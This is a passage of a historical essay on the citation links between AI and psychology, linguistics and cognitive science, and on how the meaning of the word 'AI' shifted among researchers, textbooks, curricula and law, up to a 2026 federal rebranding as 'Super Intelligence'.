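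The period each study covers also matters. A count that begins in 1993 can't show a break in 1988. One that dates papers by what later authors cite will be biased toward the topics those authors work on.

Whichever count one prefers, many researchers had left hand-written rules well before deep learning took off in 2013.

### AI's references to psychology

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph to trace references between AI and other fields since 1950. Early AI papers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. AI's references to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell steadily until 1990, while references to mathematics rose throughout.

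AI's links with psychology were already weakening when Newell and Simon published *Human Problem Solving* in 1972, and symbolic AI was dominant for almost all of the decline. The success of neural networks came much later, so it can't have caused the decline.

But a falling share of references doesn't prove that people read less psychology. In 1960 there were very few AI papers to cite, so anyone writing one had to cite other fields. By 1980 there were thousands. The early figures are also shaky, because a few papers can change them a lot. A program assigned the field labels, and some are probably wrong, since geography and art are such unlikely influences on early AI.

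Frank and colleagues also studied how often other fields cite AI. If AI produces a growing share of all papers, one would expect it to receive a growing share of other fields' references, but the social sciences' citations of AI have not kept up with its output. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank connects this with the rise of company laboratories, which have overtaken universities as the central hubs of AI research. Social scientists are less likely to cite papers from industry.

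### Language processing and linguistics

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed figures on a single field, natural language processing. It covers 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, with about 3.1 million citations to other papers and 1.8 million from other papers. A program sorted the citing and cited papers into 23 broad fields based on their titles and abstracts, with about 86% accuracy.

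In 1990, about 54% of the citations in language-processing papers went to computer science, and in 2020, 83% did. Linguistics received 60.3% of the citations to other fields in 2000 but only 26.9% in 2020, which was about 4.6% of all citations that year.

Mathematics and psychology both took larger shares of that remainder. Wahle and colleagues attribute the rise of mathematics to deep learning, and that of psychology to programs that deal with emotion, behaviour and well-being. If they are right, psychology's rise was not a return to the 1960s, when programmers wanted to know how people solve problems or understand sentences. Because the remainder was shrinking, the two fields' shares of all citations may have grown little or not at all. Across the whole period, the share of citations that went to psychology was 5 percentage points lower in language-processing papers than in the average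 field.

Wahle and colleagues summarise the spread of citations in an index. They take the share that goes to each field, square it, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. Here is how it works with only three fields:

| | Computer science | Linguistics | Psychology | Sum of squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Field B | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 | 0.34 |

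The index is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field. With 23 fields, its highest possible value is about 0.96, when each field receives an equal share.

The index for citations made by language-processing papers fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08. These figures imply a fall from about 0.60 to 0.42, which is hard to reconcile with the shares above. If 83% of citations go to computer science, that share alone adds 0.69 to the sum of squares, so the index can't be higher than 0.31. Wahle and colleagues must have calculated the two measures on different bases, and the direction of the index is more trustworthy than its level. The fall from 0.58 to 0.31 in their abstract matches the paper's separate series for fields that cite language processing.

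Natural language processing has been criticized as insular. In 1980 only 5% of its citations went to other papers in the ACL Anthology, compared with 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Some of this rise is expected, because a new field has little of its own work to cite, and by 2022 papers in language processing cited their own field about as often as papers in the average field do. But linguistics, mathematics and psychology didn't narrow in the same way over those decades. Before 2000, the most cited papers in language processing tended to cite a wider range of fields than other papers did, but between 2010 and 2020 they cited a narrower range. In a 2022 survey of the field, most respondents said that it should use more ideas from other disciplines, and that their colleagues didn't care much about doing so.

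These percentages for linguistics begin in 2000, when statistical methods had already mostly replaced hand-written grammars. They kept falling as researchers moved from models trained on linguists' annotations to networks trained on plain text. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show whether large language models have since led researchers back to linguistics and psychology.

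### What became of cognitive science

Cognitive science was supposed to keep these disciplines together. When Allan Collins, Roger Schank, Donald Norman and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, two were AI researchers and two were psychologists who leaned towards AI. In *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014) studied what the journal's articles had cited over three decades. They found that it built up a mixed base of disciplines in the 1980s, became more interdisciplinary in the 1990s and moved back into cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

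Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, went further and concluded that the field had failed to become a coherent science. They used four kinds of evidence:

- *Authors' departments.* More than half of the affiliations in the journal were with psychology. Computer science had 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3% and anthropology 1%.
- *Citations between journals.* They mapped the journals that cite *Cognitive Science* or that it cites, for 2000, 2007 and 2014. The number shrank by 23% over the period, and computer science journals dropped out.
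- *Where teachers trained.* Many staff in cognitive science departments had doctorates in psychology, though departments varied a great deal.
- *Degree courses.* North American universities did not agree on what a student of cognitive science should learn.

Several cognitive scientists replied in the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked Norman and Collins whether they had meant the field to have one unified theory, and both said no. She compared the field to a group of people with different native languages who meet to work on a common problem, each learning one or two of the others' languages. She gave connectionism as an example of why this variety is useful. The field began with the assumption that the mind operates on symbols, but its journal and conference published the connectionists despite bitter arguments.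 As a result, the field ended up with a broader idea of what a mental representation could be.

Gentner did agree that psychology had become too dominant. Psychologists were about a quarter of the journal's authors in 1978 and over half by 2008. In 2010 she had predicted that they would take over completely by 2038. She now quoted newer figures from Richard Cooper, based on the fields authors tick when they submit a paper. Psychology fell slightly, from 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, but AI and computer science dropped from 25.3% to 11.6%. Authors can tick several fields, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

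Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, accepted that psychologists had always had the most influence in the field, but criticised the analysis of journals. Núñez and colleagues had used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar journals or groups of journals until all of them form a tree. Each journal sits on only one branch, so a journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics has to be grouped with one of them, and the tree can't show that it combines the two. Schunn also noted that by 2014 *Cognitive Science* and the journals most similar to it had formed a tighter group, further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology, which doesn't suggest that psychology had taken over. He thought differences between departments were sensible, since a small department can't be strong in everything.

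Two other replies criticized the choice of evidence. *The value of diversity in cognitive science* (2019) objected that two of the four indicators covered only one of the Cognitive Science Society's two journals. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.*, argued that the field was thriving in research and teaching and that the criteria did not suit it. Some of them still built programs with explicit rules and hand-written knowledge, so for them the old partnership continued.

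Studies using different methods still reach different conclusions. *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, Oğuzhan Alaşehir's doctoral thesis on interdisciplinarity in cognitive science, used a program that turns each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar vocabulary get similar lists. It reports that the field engages in a balanced way with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Shared vocabulary doesn't establish influence, however, since a psychologist and an engineer may both write about "learning" and "networks" without having read each other. *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?*, which counted words in abstracts and keywords, found that artificial intelligence was among the field's common themes before 2010, and that later themes were more specialised, such as embodied cognition, religion and music.

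Max Coltheart, an Australian psychologist, read all 131 papers in the journal's 2021 volume for *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (2023). He judged that every one used findings from cognitive psychology, and that 77 (59%) also drew on at least one other discipline. Linguistics contributed to 38 papers, AI to 26, philosophy to 18, neuroscience to 8 and anthropology to 6. These are one reader's judgements, and he was arguing that psychology belongs at the centre of the field because work on the mind that ignores psychologists' findings is not cognitive science. Still, reading the papers avoids the main weakness of counting affiliations, since a psychologist can use a linguist's theory without sharing a department with one.

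His figures suggest that AI's ideas remained more common in cognitive science than AI researchers did. About a fifth of the papers used AI, though computer scientists made up less than a tenth of the journal's authors in the earlier count. Gentner blamed reviewers who insisted on experiments with human subjects even when a paper described a good computer model. She also noted that many AI researchers had gone to work in industry, on projects that didn't require them to think about how the mind works. The journal's founders had partly foreseen the problem. In the first issue Collins warned that the editors would be biased against papers on intelligent systems that offered no insight into how people think, however good they were. That policy would exclude most of AI today, though it excluded only part of it in 1977.

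## What the word "AI" was used for, and who counted as an AI researcher

The number of AI papers or AI researchers depends on how AI is defined. Conference organisers, universities and lawmakers have defined it differently since 1955, so some people have started or stopped counting as AI researchers without changing their work.

### Why McCarthy chose the name

In 1955 the fashionable name for research on machines that behave intelligently was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a famous mathematician at MIT, had coined the word. In a passage that Haigh quotes, McCarthy later said he invented a new term partly to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

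McCarthy gave another reason for the name in a televised debate with Lighthill in 1973. A few years before Dartmouth, he and Claude Shannon had started collecting papers for a book. Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" was too flashy, so they called the book *Automata Studies*. Most of the papers that arrived were about automata (abstract machines), and few had much to do with intelligence. So McCarthy chose a name for the summer project that stated the goal. He also said they had needed to call it something to get the money.

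The linguist Emily Bender regards the name as marketing from the start. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the four proposers needed one name for a mixed set of problems, and that it had to appeal to a sponsor and distance them from Wiener. McCarthy's account supports much of this. But Shannon had expected the name to put people off, and Newell and Simon disliked it enough to call their work "complex information processing" for several years.

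The term "machine learning" is slightly older than "artificial intelligence". In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2023) found that researchers in pattern recognition, the classification of images, sounds and other measurements, increasingly used it by 1953. They therefore already had a name for their work when McCarthy offered them "artificial intelligence".

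### How AI came to mean symbolic AI

The Dartmouth proposal had included neural networks, but the field soon excluded work of that kind. The second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in London in 1971, decided that it would no longer accept papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell recorded this in a 1982 history of the field, which Varshney (2018), in *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher*, uses to explain how the two groups separated. Newell contrasted them like this:

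| AI | Pattern recognition and cybernetics |
|---|---|
| Symbols | Continuous quantities |
| Solving problems | Recognising things |
| Psychology | Neuroscience |
| What a program can do | How a system learns |
| One step at a time | Many steps in parallel |

AI researchers worked in computer science departments, pattern recognition researchers worked mostly in electrical engineering, and the two groups held separate conferences. Newell, who had done as much as anyone to define the AI side, wrote that by almost any account pattern recognition and AI "should be a single field".

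Textbooks spread the narrower meaning to students. In his columns for Communications of the ACM, Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted, a 1977 book by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned neural networks. In its main rival, published in 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences, writing that many people had tried to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success".

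Rich's remark was harsh but not absurd in 1983, three years before the paper that made backpropagation famous. Haigh's claim that the major textbooks dealt entirely with symbolic methods has an exception. Much of Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 book on pattern classification, one of his seven, is about statistical methods, including ways of training a perceptron. Even so, a student who took an ordinary AI course in the 1980s would have learned that AI meant search, logic and knowledge representation.

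More and more students took such courses. The computing society ACM publishes model curricula for computer science degrees, and Haigh traced AI's place in them:

- The 1968 version had 22 courses, one of them on "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming". ACM recommended it only for master's students and undergraduates specialising in theory, and suggested teaching it as a survey of examples.
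- The 1978 version had an elective on knowledge representation, search and system architecture.
- A 1988 report made AI and robotics one of nine core areas of the subject.
- The 1991 version expected every student to have nine lecture hours on AI and robotics.

American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, so the narrow meaning reached a fast-growing audience. Universities also respond slowly. The market for expert systems had already collapsed by the time ACM recommended teaching symbolic AI to every student.

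Whether a project counted as AI could depend more on its sponsor than on its topic. ARPA classed its 1970s speech programme, which produced Hearsay-II and Harpy, as artificial intelligence. Jelinek's group at IBM was working on the same problem in the same years, but according to Communications of the ACM, IBM did not think of the group as doing AI. So when statistical methods won in speech recognition, some of those responsible were people whose employer had never counted them as AI researchers.

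### The years when people avoided the name

Haigh tracked the term with Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" grew steadily in the 1970s and shot up in the 1980s. At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was just as common. Both fell sharply in the 1990s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling.

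The Turing Awards show a similar gap. Four founders of AI won in the award's first decade, and Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared the 1994 prize. By Haigh's count, nobody in AI won for any year from 1995 through 2010. That count depends on what one calls AI. Leslie Valiant won the 2010 award partly for a mathematical theory of how machines can learn from examples, which most people today would classify as AI.

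Neither measure shows that researchers stopped working. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established staff left for other areas. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The name "AI" became a liability mainly in America and Britain. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that at the low point some computer scientists and engineers had avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

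Neural-network researchers had another reason to stay away, because symbolic researchers ran the main AI societies. They built up their own meeting, now called NeurIPS, which began in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the American AI society's conference. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, then chair of the main European AI conference, tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few were interested. By then some symbolic researchers wanted to reunite the two groups, but the learning researchers saw little to gain.

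A 1994 student magazine profile of Manchester University's AI group, which Haigh co-wrote, shows that the meaning of "AI" was unsettled even within one department. The group's professor described AI as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three areas of success, most recently neural networks. Two of the group's seven members worked on neural networks and had come from electrical engineering and physics. Another member, trained in philosophy, insisted that AI should stand for "automated inference".

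### Russell and Norvig's wider definition

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard undergraduate textbook worldwide. They organised it around the agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is an example of the simplest of their four kinds of agent. The most capable kind weighs uncertain outcomes and chooses the action with the best expected result. Their definition of an agent doesn't mention symbols, so it allows any method that helps an agent choose well.

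Russell credited Judea Pearl, who had begun as an expert on heuristic search, with making such a book possible. In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows with probabilities run from causes to effects. Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100, and a lawn is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. It will be wet on 18 rainy days and 8 dry ones, so if the lawn is wet, the probability that it has rained is 18 out of 26, or 69%. A person can draw the arrows, as in a symbolic program, and a computer can estimate the probabilities from data. Russell recalled that leading researchers from both camps adopted the method within a few years.

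Neural networks also came back into the textbook, but had only one of its 27 chapters. The book widened AI mainly towards probability and economics, and kept search, logic and planning.

### Deep learning takes the name

After AlexNet's victory in 2012, companies and journalists began to call neural networks "AI", while many of the people who built them still said "machine learning" or "deep learning". Varshney describes the label as arriving "from the outside in", as start-ups and established firms added "AI" to their names. He counted the papers at the American AI society's conference that had the word "neural" in their titles:

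| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 30 | 29 | 92 |

The number of deep learning papers jumped at the machine-learning conferences in 2013, and the traditional AI community followed about three years later. Varshney concludes that hype drove the change, because researchers persuaded by the technical merits would have moved sooner. Other explanations are possible. By 2016 neural networks were also beating other methods in translation, a subject the AI conference had always covered, and the conference grew several times larger over the period.

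His own career is better evidence. He trained as an electrical engineer and joined the mathematical sciences department of IBM Research, where he worked on "predictive analytics", which his colleagues later called "data science". At the end of 2017 IBM reorganised its research division, and he became an AI researcher without changing the content of his research.

The Berkeley statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan wrote in his April 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" that most of what the public was calling AI was what researchers had called machine learning for decades. He also described "an interesting reversal", in which Wiener's agenda had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". This is fair for statistics and feedback, which Wiener's followers had studied and symbolic researchers mostly had not. But McCarthy's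 1955 proposal had also listed "neuron nets", so the name was partly returning to something it had covered then.

### Who joined and who left

Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon had worked, founded the first academic department of machine learning in 2006, when few people wanted to use the name AI. It started the first undergraduate degree in AI in 2018, by which time the name was popular. Jeremy Avigad, a logician, writes in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) that when he arrived there in 1996, logic was prominent in departments from computer science to psychology and linguistics. By 2025 he could not find the word "logic" anywhere on the university's web pages about AI. However, students on the AI degree still take a course on representation and problem solving that covers the old symbolic topics.

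Some symbolic methods continued under other names. One is constraint programming, which solves problems like Sudoku. The programmer lists the unknowns (the empty cells), the values each can take (1 to 9) and the combinations that break the rules (a repeated number in a row, column or box), and a general program searches for a solution. Gene Freuder came to the field through a machine-vision project at MIT's AI laboratory. In an interview (Scallan, 2026, *Thinking big*), he recalled hearing that the French railways scheduled their locomotives this way. He thought the field suffered because its name was not "very flashy".

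Machine learning also changed its membership. Many of the people who used that name around 1980 were symbolic researchers who wanted to know how knowledge grows. Winston's program from around 1970, which learned what an arch is, shows what they meant by learning:

1. The program receives a description of an arch, in which two upright blocks stand apart and support a third.
2. It then receives a "near miss", in which the third block lies on the ground. Since this is the only difference, the program notes that an arch *must* have its top block supported.
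3. In another near miss, the two uprights touch. The program notes that they must *not* touch.
4. Finally it sees a real arch with a wedge on top. It now accepts a more general kind of object there, where before it had accepted only a brick.

The result is a short description that a person can read and correct, and the program needs only a handful of well-chosen examples.

Pat Langley belonged to this group. According to a short biography, *Pat Langley*, he was the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986. He looked back at the field in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011). His talk slides, *Intelligent behavior in humans and machines*, list early programs that modelled how people form categories, solve problems, learn language and make discoveries. He stresses that these researchers studied how people and machines acquire "cognitive structures" and were not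 interested in "tuning statistical parameters".

That aim largely disappeared from machine learning during the 1990s. One likely cause is the collection of shared data sets that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, started in 1987. Most were tables in which each row described a case and gave its correct label. Researchers could easily compare programs by how many labels they predicted correctly, but they had no comparable way to score a model of how a child learns grammar. In 2012 Langley founded another journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, for work closer to the older aims.

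Langley's account is accurate about the people he worked with, but his starting point makes the change look bigger than it was. Pattern-recognition researchers had been using "machine learning" in something much closer to its present sense since the early 1950s. Symbolic researchers adopted the term for a decade or so, and then the statistical meaning took over again.

Philosophers, by contrast, became "full members of the AI research community", according to an editorial in *Minds and Machines*, after earlier having mainly criticised the field's assumptions. The journal publishes such philosophers, so this account may be a little optimistic.

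### What the law calls AI

Lawmakers never adopted the everyday meaning. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. The US Congress used almost the same wording in an act that took effect in January 2021, and its definition is now in the U.S. Code under *Definitions* for AI policy. Both definitions describe what a system does, as Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent does, and neither requires the system to learn.

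The OECD revised its definition in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows the new version closely. An AI system must now infer from its input how to produce its outputs. The Act's preamble lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques for doing this, and excludes software that only carries out operations by rules people have written. This line is difficult to draw, because people also wrote all of MYCIN's rules.

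The European Commission tried to clarify the matter in guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because these draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. They exclude "classical heuristics", and their example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by rules of thumb. The results look odd next to everyday speech:

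| System | Everyday use in 2026 | U.S. Code, read literally | EU Act with the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI | AI | AI |
| A medical expert system like MYCIN | Hardly ever AI | AI | AI |
| A chess program with search and hand-written scoring | Sometimes, as in "playing against the AI" | AI | Not AI |

Newell and Simon would have been surprised by the last column, since they thought heuristic search was central to intelligence. But the Commission had a practical reason for the exclusions. The Act imposes duties on companies, and without some exclusions it might cover a lot of ordinary software. Including expert systems makes practical sense too, because someone refused a loan by a computer is no better off if the rules were written by hand.

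### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, reports, websites and other documents, though not in statutes. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order changes the terminology but not the scope of the law. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever the U.S. Code already counts as artificial intelligence.

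Taken literally, this definition makes MYCIN a form of Super Intelligence, but the industry uses "superintelligence" for a mostly hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The definition may change. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one for Congress.

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied with the change from "AI" to "superintelligence" by early December, but that both terms were still in use. A State Department page described one project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Trump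 explained the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", and he has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

### A brand or a field

In *History of artificial intelligence*, Haigh (2025) thinks the best way to understand this history is to treat AI as a brand, and the book he is writing has the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. He thinks every discipline is a brand to some extent, so he doesn't mean this as an insult. AI is unusual because its name reveals so little about its methods. People have used the name to sell projects to sponsors, degrees to students and start-ups to investors, while the technology behind it changed completely.

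Haigh compares the name "AI" with names from business computing, such as "electronic data processing" and "management information systems". Those went out of fashion within a couple of decades, but "AI" survived even though the field repeatedly failed to deliver what it promised. He suggests that science fiction may have kept the name in use, because "AI" evokes thinking machines in a way that "knowledge-based system" or "large language model" doesn't.

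Bender is harsher. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that putting chatbots, chess programs and protein-folding systems under one name lets sellers use the chatbots' fluency to make the rest look clever. In her view these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That is true of protein folding, where the best systems are specialised, but much less true of language, where one large model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about medicine, tasks that would each have needed a separate program in 1980.

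The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name than "artificial intelligence". Haigh objects that the name fits today's systems but not the ones that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s.

Haigh and Bender both see AI as more than a brand. Bender also describes it as a research field with its own conferences and journals. Haigh recalls learning an established body of techniques when he studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s. In his *AI History Project*, he writes that AI was both a "normal science", with lab assignments and textbooks, and a promise of a revolution that was always a decade away.

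The use of "AI" as a brand explains why Varshney became an AI researcher when IBM reorganised his department, but not why universities kept teaching AI through the 1990s, when the name was bad for business. The continuity is clearest in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its fourth edition, published in 2020, has several chapters on neural networks and deep learning, but it still covers search and logic first.
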